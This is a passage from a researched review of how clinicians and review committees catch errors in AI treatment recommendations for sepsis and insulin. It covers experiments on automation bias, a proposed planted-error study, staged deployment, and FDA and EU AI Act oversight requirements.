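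A score of 0.357 for practising psychiatrists also raises doubts about the scale. McCradden (2021) points out in a letter on the study, *When is accuracy off-target?*, that patients and doctors choose antidepressants together, and that side effects, preferences and cost all matter. A psychiatrist who picks a cheaper drug for a patient without good insurance might score 0.5 and still have chosen well. This makes the absolute scores hard to interpret, but it doesn't easily explain why they fell when the advice was wrong.

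Clinicians who knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it. Greater familiarity went with more confidence and slightly lower accuracy, so clinicians who reject more recommendations are not necessarily better at judging them.

### Extreme doses in a simulated ward

Intensive care doctors did much better in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). The team included Komorowski, who led the work on the AI Clinician. In the study, 38 doctors worked one at a time in a mock ward with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, for a total of 228 cases. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour,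 then saw the advice on a screen and could revise the doses. Finally, the researchers asked whether the doctor would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

The advice was unsafe for two of the six patients. Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (44 of 152). When the advice was unsafe, they either stopped it or asked for a senior opinion 92% of the time.

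The researchers had invented all the advice, and they defined "unsafe" as an extreme overdose or underdose. One example was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this strict definition may overstate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice. Doctors would find it much harder to catch a real policy's error if it recommended 20% too much fluid.

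The abstract also describes the 92% as rejections and compares it with 29% for safe advice. The comparison is unfair because only the 92% includes requests for help. Doctors asked for a senior opinion after 36% of the safe recommendations, so they stopped or escalated between 36% and 65% of those. There is no sign that doctors who missed the danger were especially likely to ask for help. They asked in about seven of the 13 cases (54%) where they had not stopped unsafe advice, compared with 57% of unsafe recommendations overall. Even before seeing any advice, doctors wanted a second opinion 40% of the time.

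False alarms matter more when unsafe recommendations are rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 recommendations are unsafe and doctors behave as they did in this study. They would stop about 17 of the 20, along with 284 safe ones. Some of those 284 decisions would reflect reasonable differences of opinion, since the doctors' own starting doses for the same patient varied widely, but a hospital would have trouble telling which 17 of the stopped recommendations were unsafe.

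Doctors could stop the advice and still be affected by it. The researchers measured how far each doctor's dose moved towards the recommended one, from 0 for no movement to 1 for adopting it. This fraction did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Since the unsafe doses were much further from the doctors' initial doses, the same fraction meant a bigger change. Vasopressor doses moved by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Doctors whose doses moved most tended to ask for a second opinion, which is somewhat reassuring.

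Each doctor had two unsafe cases, and in one of them the nurse then tried three times to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, dropped their objection and allowed the unsafe dose. A review committee has the same weakness, perhaps more so, because a junior member may have to disagree with a professor instead of a researcher reading from a script.

### Do doctors use explanations?

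Half of the doctors in the mock ward also provided usable eye-tracking data. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) report in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* that these 19 doctors looked at the advice screen more often when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. The screen offered four explanations: the advantage over other doses, the predicted change in mortality, the five most important variables and three influential past patients. An explanation received an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference that could be due to chance.

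The doctors apparently noticed that a dose was odd without needing to know why the program had chosen it. But attention to the explanations increased by 25%, not far below the 37% for the whole screen, and the sample was too small to rule out a real increase. These doctors also belong to the group of 38, so their data are not a second experiment.

Explanations also made little difference in an earlier test with realistic advice. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) had 86 intensive care doctors prescribe fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients each on a computer. Sometimes the doctors saw no advice, sometimes other doctors' doses, and sometimes a recommendation from the AI Clinician, with or without a ranking of the variables behind it. Compared with doses prescribed without advice, the recommendation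 alone shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml per hour, and the recommendation with the ranking shifted them by 85. Vasopressor doses shifted by 0.05 with or without the ranking. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful were no more likely to follow the advice that came with them. Nobody knows the right dose for these patients, so the experiment cannot show whether the shifts were improvements.

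In a 2023 bedside simulation by Sivaraman and colleagues, 24 clinicians thought aloud as they worked. Explanations made them more confident in the system and more inclined to call it useful. However, they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time whether the recommendation came with or without an explanation, compared with 33% when they received no advice. With 24 decisions in each condition, the difference between receiving advice and not receiving it was about two decisions.

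Half of the clinicians accepted some parts of the advice and rejected others, for example taking the fluid but not the vasopressor, or the drug but not the dose. Seven ignored the advice throughout. Three either accepted or overrode each recommendation as a whole, and two relied on at least part of it every time. One clinician was puzzled that the explanation listed blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, when a pressure reading seemed the obvious reason for the advice. Investigating this might lead a committee to a fault in the model, but the clinician had a patient to treat and spent the effort guessing what the program was doing.

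Perhaps the most discouraging result comes from a 2023 trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, in which clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure with help from models, some of them deliberately biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed the bias openly, highlighting irrelevant information such as low bone density in patients over 80. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that the 457 clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they were shown a biased model's predictions and explanations.

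Like the clinicians in the 2023 trial, the doctors who caught the asthma error in the pneumonia model saw an irrelevant-looking pattern on a display. But the doctors were examining a model before use, with the effect of asthma shown separately, while the trial clinicians were diagnosing one patient at a time. This difference suggests that clinicians catch a visible fault more easily when their task is to look for faults, although one success and one trial cannot establish this.

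### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Newer trials mostly confirm that wrong advice does harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) showed 259 clinicians real cases of respiratory failure with predictions from a working model. Where the model was wrong, its predictions lowered the accuracy of treatment decisions from 62% to 50%. The drop was 10 points for physicians and 18 for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, but the study was too small to compare the groups formally.

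The same trial tested a remedy that matters for cautious treatment policies. For some clinicians, the program hid its wrong predictions and displayed a message that it deferred to them. Accuracy recovered only to 55%:

| Condition | Accuracy | Needed treatment withheld | Unneeded treatment given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction hidden | 55% | 42% | 41% |

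Jabbour and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. When the model showed no prediction for a condition, clinicians may have taken this as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though everyone in this group had first confirmed that it meant no such thing. Or the conditions still on the screen may have come to mind more easily. Fatigue may also explain the result. The cases without a model always came first, so tired clinicians could have missed more treatments later on, and the share missed was almost the same whether the program showed its wrong predictions or hid them. Either way, the follow-up policy by Sharma, Benac and colleagues deferred to doctors in more than 95% of hypotension decisions, and we can't assume that doctors will then act as they would without the program.

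Doctors trained in AI can still miss wrong recommendations. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial from the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six invented patients. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's advice, and according to NEJM Clinician about 70% did. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. If the errors affected only the diagnoses of those three patients, the gap on those patients was about 23 points. The trial had no group without advice, so part of the gap may reflect the absence of correct advice rather than harm from the errors.

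By contrast, physicians in one recent study did better than the poor advice they saw. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 critical care physicians four to six difficult sepsis cases each. The advice came from a real model that finds similar past patients and recommends the treatment with the lowest mortality among them. A panel of five specialists had rated 14 to 16 possible treatments for each case. Always following the model's single recommendation would have led to a top-rated treatment in only 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose a top-rated treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.1% for physicians without advice, though the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

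When the advice was poor, physicians often adapted it by choosing a neighbouring treatment, such as the recommended fluids with a different vasopressor plan. Neighbouring treatments were top-rated far more often than those further away. Some physicians said that a surprising recommendation made them look at the patient again, and one felt as if somebody were watching over them.

The neighbouring treatments may also have been good partly by luck. There were only six cases, and in those with poor advice the best treatment seems often to have been one step from the recommendation. A physician who moved halfway towards the poor advice would choose a good treatment without recognising that the advice was poor. If the best treatment had been in the opposite direction, the same move would have done harm. Physicians with advice also chose the exact recommended treatment more often than those without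 it (26.8% against 8.0%), and this increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor.

The experiment is evidence against policies that offer two or three treatments and leave the choice to the clinician. Physicians who saw several options chose a top-rated treatment 47.9% of the time, about the same as without advice. One complained that "it is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". With a list of treatments to avoid, the rate was 42.9%, significantly lower than with a single recommendation. The options came from a model that was weak on such cases, so better options might help more.

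### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Wrong advice | Own choice recorded first | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues | A poorly rated antidepressant | No | Score fell from 0.357 to 0.299 |
| Festor and colleagues | An extreme dose | Yes | Doctors stopped 83% |
| Jabbour and colleagues, 2025 | A real model's wrong diagnosis | No | Accuracy fell from 62% to 50% |
| Sivaraman and colleagues, 2026 | A real model's weak treatment choice | No | 56.3% top-rated, 47.1% without advice |

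The size of the error probably explains much of the difference. In the mock ward, the eye-tracked doctors' final vasopressor doses differed from the unsafe recommendations by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and from the safe ones by 0.04. A doctor needs only a rough idea of the right dose to reject a recommendation that far off. The wrong antidepressant, however, was an ordinary drug, and to spot the problem a clinician had to connect it with one line of the patient's history.

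Expertise helps people catch wrong recommendations, but even skilled people can abandon a judgement they would have got right. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The suggested rating was correct for the first ten, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a similar pattern in skin diagnosis, where explanations made laypeople rely more on AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

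Recording one's own choice before seeing the recommendation is popular, but the evidence for it is limited. The doctors in the mock ward did this and caught most of the unsafe doses, but there was no comparison group that skipped the step. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites earlier work in which designs that force people to think for themselves reduced over-reliance but were harder to use. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of AI help with diagnosis, clinicians who got the AI's opinion first scored 3 points higher than those who got it second, but the difference was not significant. That trial measured overall performance, though, and getting the AI's opinion first could raise the average score while making the occasional wrong opinion more dangerous.

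The wording of the question may matter as much as these other factors. Festor and colleagues asked doctors directly whether they would stop the dose. The other clinical experiments asked only for a diagnosis or a treatment and inferred from the answer whether the wrong advice had influenced it. The mock ward results depended on the measure, since most doctors stopped the unsafe doses but their own prescriptions moved towards them. A committee must also answer the direct question, so the 83% figure may be a better guide to its performance than the others, at least for extreme errors.

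The experiments compared here differ in many ways at once, including specialty, realism and the share of advice that was wrong. The comparisons suggest that reviewers will catch a rule that gives a litre of fluid to a nearly healthy patient but will often miss one whose threshold is slightly wrong. Reviewers are least likely to catch a harmful treatment that doctors already believe in. Writing down their own choices first would not help in that case, because they would choose the same treatment.

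### One recommendation or a whole rule

All of the clinical experiments test bedside review, with one patient and one recommendation at a time. Participants in the apartment experiments saw a complete formula, but they too gave one price at a time. Apparently, as of 2026, nobody has given clinical teams a complete short policy with known errors and counted how many they found.

A team reading a whole rule has some advantages over the people in these experiments. It can compare lines, and so could notice that the septic shock tree assigns the later drug to patients with better blood pressure. It also has more time than the physicians in the 2026 sepsis experiment, who took a median of 106 seconds per case, and its members know their job is to find faults.

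Other differences make the team's job harder. A line such as "lactate above 4, age over 60" describes thousands of people, and a doctor who would recognise the wrong dose for a particular patient may not think of that patient when reading the line. The team also has no patient to examine. The apartment experiments give a reason to worry about longer rules, because people who saw all eight weights did worst even on ordinary apartments.

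Some of the lessons are easy to apply here. If people who can see a formula overlook odd cases until someone points them out, whoever prepares the review should put a few unusual patients next to each line. The searches that Ji and colleagues used on the AI Clinician would find such patients.

### A study with planted errors

Researchers could test whether readability helps by planting known errors in a policy and randomly assigning teams to a readable or an opaque version of it. With real hospital records, nobody knows the right treatment for each patient, so the records should come from a simulator in which the researchers have set the effect of every treatment. They would fit a small decision tree to the simulated records, check that it works and then add the errors.

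Both versions of the policy must agree on the treatment for every patient. One group of teams would see the tree. The other would have a program that returns a treatment for any patient they enter, along with a ranking of the important variables. Both groups would get the same example patients, the same statistics and two hours. If the second group got less, the experiment would test the value of extra information instead of readability.

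The errors should range from blatant to invisible:

| Planted error | Example | What a team needs to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme dose | A litre of fluid for nearly normal measurements | Basic clinical knowledge |
| Reversed condition | A vasopressor if blood pressure is above 60 | Attention to the wording, or two contrasting patients |
| Shifted threshold | Treatment starts at a lactate of 6 instead of 3 | An opinion about the cutoff |
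| Missing contraindication | Fluids despite fluid in the lungs | A variable that the rule never mentions |
| Harmful favourite | A trusted drug that raises mortality in the simulator | Evidence from outside the records |

The tree should help most when a condition has been reversed or a threshold shifted, because teams reviewing the opaque policy would have to find these errors by testing it on example patients. Extreme doses might be equally obvious in both versions. Both groups will probably miss a harmful treatment that clinicians favour. If they do, the study should record how confident they were when they approved it.

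Some correct recommendations should also look surprising. A team that objects to everything will find every error, so the score has to include how many correct recommendations it rejected. Teams should not know how many errors there are, and some should receive a tree without any. An objection should count only if it identifies the faulty recommendation and gives a relevant reason, since a vague complaint about the whole policy would not help anyone repair it.

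Half of the teams in each group could write down their own treatments before seeing the policy's, which would test that habit properly for the first time. After the review, the researchers could also run each team's corrected policy in the simulator to see whether the simulated patients do better, because a team may find a real fault and replace it with another.

The study would need about 216 clinicians, close to the 220 in the antidepressant experiment and the 228 in the experiment on difficult sepsis cases. With 36 teams of three in each group, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference if teams with the opaque version found half of eight planted errors and teams with the tree found 65%. This estimate assumes that finding one error makes a team only slightly more likely to find another (a correlation of 0.1). Detecting the same difference for one particular error, such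 as the shifted threshold, would take about 166 teams in each group, so a study with 36 could give only a rough idea of which errors a readable rule helps people find.

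## Deciding what follows the review

After a clinical team has read a rule and listed its objections, it has to decide what to do with the rule. The team can approve it, reject it or choose another option, and these choices require different evidence.

| Decision | When it fits | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | The benefit disappears in unseen patients, or modest hidden bias could explain it | The statistical checks are enough |
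| Restrict | Some lines have enough data and others do not | A new estimate in which everyone outside the restriction gets current practice |
| Amend | A line ignores a contraindication, or nobody can defend a threshold | A new estimate for the amended rule, preferably in unused data |
| Send to a prospective study | The rule is plausible, but records cannot settle whether it helps | Agreement among doctors that either treatment would be acceptable |
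| Allow limited use | A prospective study found a benefit, or at least no harm | The study's results, and a way to stop quickly |

A committee can make two of these decisions at once. For example, it could reject the septic shock tree because its questions added nothing in unseen patients, and still propose a trial of early epinephrine.

A restriction has to be something a doctor can apply. The septic shock study left out patients according to their estimated treatment probabilities, which nobody can work out at the bedside. The team needs a clinical condition instead, such as "not for patients with chronic liver disease", and a statistician has to check that it removes roughly the right patients. Zhao adds that absolute exclusions should not exist only as large penalties in the reward, because other gains can outweigh a penalty.

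### Who decides and what they record

The committee should include junior doctors, who may rely on the rule most. In the mock ward experiment by Festor and colleagues, junior doctors asked for a second opinion 70% of the time and senior doctors 28%.

Nurses should take part because they adjust fluids and vasopressors between the doctors' rounds. Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, showed three nurses the AI Clinician's advice for a real patient. Seven hours into treatment she was passing very little urine, and the program recommended nearly twice as much fluid as she had received. One nurse objected that this risked fluid overload and wanted other measures, such as diuretics, alongside any fluid. Another could not see why the program continued a small vasopressor dose after blood pressure had reached its target. The example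 covers only one patient, and a doctor might have raised the same objections, but both are specific enough for a committee to investigate.

A pharmacist can check for interactions and contraindications, and ask about doses that the rule leaves out. A statistician can tell the others which objections they could answer with the data. Safety engineers may also be useful. The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* reports that they worked with clinicians and AI scientists on a safer version of the AI Clinician, using a method that requires researchers to define undesirable behaviour. A committee could write its own list of unacceptable treatments before it sees the rule.

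Someone with no stake in the rule should chair the meeting. The developers need to be there to answer questions, but they should leave before the decision.

Members should submit their objections in writing before the discussion, since two junior doctors in the mock ward gave up correct objections under mild pressure. The record should keep the original wording of each objection, including those that members later withdrew, along with the evidence and the resolution. It should distinguish "we checked this and it was fine" from "we could not check this and went ahead". The committee should also write down why it approved the rule, for which patients, and what would make it withdraw approval.

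Zhao proposes an "evidence card" for each policy, which would list the data sources, every part of the reward, the assumptions about confounding and the policies researchers rejected during development. The last item is easy to forget, but a committee that sees only the final rule cannot tell how many others were tried before it.

### Moving one threshold

Suppose a rule gives vasopressin to patients who need at least 0.25 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute one hour after shock begins. The threshold is realistic, since de Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, studied a hospital whose protocol used the same dose. The doctors on the committee think 0.25 is too late and change it to 0.15. In invented records of 1,000 patients, the change looks like this:

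| Norepinephrine dose | Patients | Received vasopressin | Original rule | Amended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | 400 | 10 | No | No |
| 0.15 to 0.24 | 200 | 30 | No | Yes |
| 0.25 or more | 400 | 200 | Yes | Yes |

The amended rule treats 600 patients instead of 400. Only the middle row matters for comparing the two rules, and only 30 patients in that row received the drug. The 200 treated patients in the last row don't help with this comparison, though they may have made the original rule look well supported.

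If 9 of the 30 treated patients died (30%) and 68 of the 170 untreated patients died (40%), the amendment seems to lower mortality by 10 points in this group and by 2 points overall. But the 95% interval for the group runs from 28 points lower to 8 points higher, and it doesn't account for hidden differences in severity. The amended rule is a new policy, so the old estimate does not apply to it.

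The change would affect even more patients if the rule ran continuously. A patient whose dose rises to 0.40 passes 0.15 on the way, so the amended rule would also start vasopressin earlier in many of the 400 sickest patients, whose treatment the committee did not intend to change.

The record of the meeting might look like this:

| Objection | Evidence | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor: 0.25 is too late | 30 treated patients in the new range | Threshold changed to 0.15; new estimate needed |
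| Pharmacist: early vasopressin may disturb the heart rhythm | A small study at another hospital | Not resolved; count rhythm problems in any study |
| Nurse: the rule gives no dose | Dose used in a current trial | Fixed rate of 0.03 units per minute added |

The pharmacist's evidence could come from de Nadal. Among patients whose treatment departed from the protocol, 9 of the 19 who started vasopressin early (47.4%) developed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, compared with 5 of the 38 who reached 0.25 and did not get vasopressin (13.2%). There were too few patients to decide the matter, and the two groups differed in more than timing, but the difference is a good reason to count rhythm problems.

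Ideally, the statisticians would estimate the amended rule's value using records from patients that nobody has used before. If the committee chose 0.15 after seeing how the test patients fared, data from those patients will tend to make 0.15 look better than it is. Zhao also wants held-out patients who played no part in tuning. Researchers can set aside several sets of records at the start and use one for each amendment, although this makes each set smaller. They can also use another hospital's records or wait for new patients.

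Waiting for more patients would take years. De Nadal's hospital had 155 eligible patients in 2023. If a fifth of them fell in the middle row and 15% of those received vasopressin, as in the example, the hospital would add about five such patients a year and take about six years to double the original 30. A prospective study would be faster because investigators could assign the drug.

### The order of the next steps

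Zhao's review arranges the evidence for a learned policy as a six-step ladder: a sound definition of the problem, data that can support the comparison, an estimate of the policy's value, stress tests of that estimate, prospective evaluation, and monitoring after launch. Clinicians who read a rule contribute mainly to the first step, where Zhao lists stakeholder review, and perhaps to the stress tests. The ladder is one researcher's proposal, and nobody has tested whether following it prevents harm, but the order makes sense because each step exposes patients to a little more risk than the one before.

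Before involving any patients, researchers should test the policy on another hospital's records. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (2025) reports such a test for a learned insulin policy. The policy's estimated reward exceeded that of clinicians by 1.29 points in the original hospital's data, but by only 0.39 points in the outside data.

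**Silent running** comes next. The software calculates advice for current patients, but the people treating them don't see it. The team learns whether the measurements arrive in time and in the right units, and how often the advice differs from what doctors do. If the rule is short, a nurse or doctor can work out the advice by hand for 50 patients and compare it with the software's output. Silent running cannot show whether following the advice would help patients, because nobody follows it.

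In **limited decision support**, some clinicians see the advice and can override it, which lets the team learn how the rule fits into a working day. Clinicians may often not follow even a very simple rule. De Nadal found that doctors followed the one-threshold vasopressin protocol for 98 of 155 patients (63.2%), so a value estimate that assumes full compliance is unrealistic.

De Nadal also found that 30.6% of the patients treated according to protocol died, compared with 52.6% of the others. De Nadal warns against concluding that the protocol caused the difference, partly because doctors may depart from a protocol when a patient is unusually ill. A hospital will face the same problem whenever it compares patients whose doctors accepted the advice with patients whose doctors did not.

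A **controlled trial** avoids this problem by assigning the advice at random. It is worth running even if the earlier results look good. Festor and colleagues mention a kidney injury alert that performed well on past records but worsened outcomes when hospitals used it.

A readable rule can make the trial much smaller, because anyone who reads both versions can see which patients would get different advice, and the trial can enrol only those. In the vasopressin example, the two versions give the same advice for 800 of every 1,000 patients. If the amendment lowers mortality by 2 points overall, from 40% to 38%, a trial that randomises everybody needs nearly 19,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial that randomises only patients in the middle row, where mortality would fall from 40% to 30%, needs about 700. The hospitals would still have to screen about 3,500 patients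 to find them, but that is feasible.

**Monitoring** continues as long as the hospital uses the rule. Zhao recommends tracking which treatments the policy recommends, how often clinicians override it, outcomes by subgroup and changes in data quality, with a plan for withdrawing the policy if something shifts. Problems will show up in the recommendations and overrides sooner than in deaths. In a hospital with 155 septic shock patients a year and 39% mortality, a 5-point rise means about eight more deaths a year. That is only 1.3 standard errors and could easily be chance. A broken data feed that doubles the number of vasopressin recommendations would be obvious within weeks.

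### Which learned policies have reached patients

By late 2026, a few had, and the clearest results concern insulin.

| Policy | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin, reinforcement learning | 16 hospital patients, no comparison group | Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L |
| Insulin, machine learning | Randomised trial, 149 hospital patients, 5 days | 76.4% of time in target range, against 73.6% with senior doctors |
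| AI Clinician, reinforcement learning | Real-time bedside study in four intensive care units | Apparently none published yet |

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, went through the stages of testing in roughly Zhao's order. They first compared the program's doses with those of 15 doctors for 40 past patients, using an expert panel's doses as the reference. The program was off by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones. After a second retrospective test and a trial run in the hospital's computer system, they treated 16 patients, none of whom had severe hypoglycemia. The patients' glucose fell, but this is weak evidence of benefit because patients on insulin in hospital would usually improve anyway. The study did show that the program could run on a ward.

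Several of the same researchers then ran a randomised trial, reported in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025). Patients at three Shanghai hospitals received insulin doses from either a program or senior specialists, and doctors reviewed the program's doses on their morning rounds. The paper describes the program as machine learning but does not call it reinforcement learning. Patients in the program group spent 2.7 percentage points more time in the target range, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 8.0. The whole interval was above −6, the limit the researchers had set beforehand, so the program was not inferior to the specialists.

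This is good evidence for five days of treatment in specialist diabetes wards. The trial excluded patients with severe heart, liver or kidney disease. The three specialists who set the comparison doses were co-authors and knew which group they were treating, which might have affected their dosing. However, glucose sensors measured the outcome automatically, patients could not see the readings, and doctors did not use them to set doses.

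Insulin is also an easier case than sepsis, because a doctor sees the effect of a dose by the next day. The AI Clinician has progressed more slowly. In a first study, researchers showed its advice on recent patients to off-duty intensive care clinicians. In the follow-up, described in Veeva's registry entry *AI Clinician XP2*, the program runs in real time on bedside computers in four units across two NHS trusts.

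Zhao also cites a 2014 study of a learned controller for the anaesthetic propofol in human volunteers, and notes that randomisation has been more common in phone-based health programs than in hospital treatment. Those programs mostly measure short-term behaviour, such as physical activity, and a poorly timed message does little harm.

None of the three policies in the table is a short rule that a clinical team could read as a whole. There is apparently still no prospective evidence on whether a learned policy does better after clinicians have read and corrected it.

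Such a test may come soonest for vasopressin. OVISS, a 2025 reinforcement learning study, used past records to train a model to decide when to start the drug. According to Lesnick's summary for doctors, the model recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while only 31% received it, and recommended starting it at a lower median norepinephrine dose (0.20 instead of 0.37). Patients whose treatment agreed with the model had lower odds of death (adjusted odds ratio 0.81). This result again compares patients whose doctors happened to agree with the model's advice with patients whose doctors did not, and Lesnick does not regard it as a reason to change practice.

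Separately, researchers are testing fixed thresholds. The University of Aberdeen's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial* page describes a trial that randomises groups of patients, rather than individuals, to a lower or higher threshold and later switches each group to the other. According to BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, the trial has 2,050 participants and the lower threshold is 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute. A smaller pilot at the Cleveland Clinic, listed in FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock*, uses the hospital's record system to randomise about 300 patients to early or standard vasopressin.

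People chose these thresholds, but the same designs would suit a rule with one or two thresholds learned by an algorithm. These designs would not test the OVISS model, because its median starting dose of 0.20 summarises many different recommendations and is not itself a rule.

### What the law requires

The United States exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. In its guidance on these conditions, revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wants developers to describe in plain language the intended users and patients, the required inputs, the logic of the algorithm, and the data and studies behind it.

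A readable rule shows almost all of the logic behind a recommendation. A doctor can see that the software recommended vasopressin for a patient because the dose was 0.27 and the threshold is 0.25. The rule does not show why the threshold is 0.25, how many patients' data support it or which of this patient's measurements were missing, so the developer has to supply those facts separately. The condition also concerns the professional who uses the software, so a committee's earlier approval does not replace the treating doctor's own chance to review the recommendation.

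Urgency is a bigger obstacle, because the FDA considers people making critical, time-sensitive decisions unlikely to have time for an independent review, however clear the explanation. Treating septic shock probably involves such decisions. The FDA also tolerates software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate. But learned policies are most useful where doctors disagree, which suggests that more than one option is appropriate. A policy that doesn't qualify for the exemption is a medical device, and its developer has to meet the FDA's requirements for one.

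Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its advice, and stop it. The Act also requires the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Software that guides treatment will usually be high-risk, because European device law generally requires an outside body to assess it.

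A readable rule helps with interpretation and makes some malfunctions easy to spot, such as advice that contradicts the printed threshold. But its wording does not add to a doctor's authority to override it or protect anyone from over-reliance. Reviewing the rule before use also does not replace the oversight during use that Article 14 covers.

The Act as passed in 2024 applies these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so developers should check which date is in force before planning.

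Both sets of requirements apply to software, so a hospital that prints a short learned rule of four lines on a card and adopts it as an ordinary protocol would probably fall outside them, although following the card could do just as much harm. The hospital could still review the rule in the same way.

### What review costs

If each of a committee's seven members spends three hours reading and four hours in meetings, a review takes 49 hours of staff time, which is little compared with a trial. But if the developers refit the rule every quarter, repeating the full review each time takes 196 hours a year, and the later meetings are likely to get less attention than the first.

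Reviewers can save time by comparing the new rule with the old one, as long as they compare the advice patients receive as well as the wording. Moving a threshold in the first clause of a decision list changes which patients reach the second clause, even if its text stays the same, so the reviewers have to recheck every clause below the change. The statisticians should run both versions on the same recent patients and list those whose advice differs. If the advice differs for 60 patients out of 1,000, the committee can concentrate on those 60. A hospital can also refuse routine updates and refit the rule only when monitoring or new medical evidence justifies it. In the United States, device makers can agree on some planned changes with the FDA in advance, which avoids a new application but does not establish whether the changed rule suits the hospital's patients.

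Approval may also make bedside doctors less careful. A doctor who knows that a committee has examined every line has reason to question the advice less, and the experiments on wrong recommendations suggest that many doctors already question it too little. Nobody seems to have measured how much a committee's approval adds to the problem.

In the insulin trial, doctors adopted 752 of the program's 760 recommendations (98.9%), which suggests how routine acceptance can become. Nearly all of the recommendations may have been good, and the patients' glucose levels are consistent with that. But if 2% of the doses (about 15) had been wrong, the doctors would have let at least seven through, because they changed only eight. The trial did not include deliberate errors, so it cannot show whether the morning review would have caught any.

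Hospitals can test this in simulation by occasionally giving doctors a case in which the approved rule is wrong. They can also show the committee's unresolved objections alongside the advice. For example, a recommendation for more fluid could appear with the note "the committee had no data on urine output", so the doctor knows to check urine output first.
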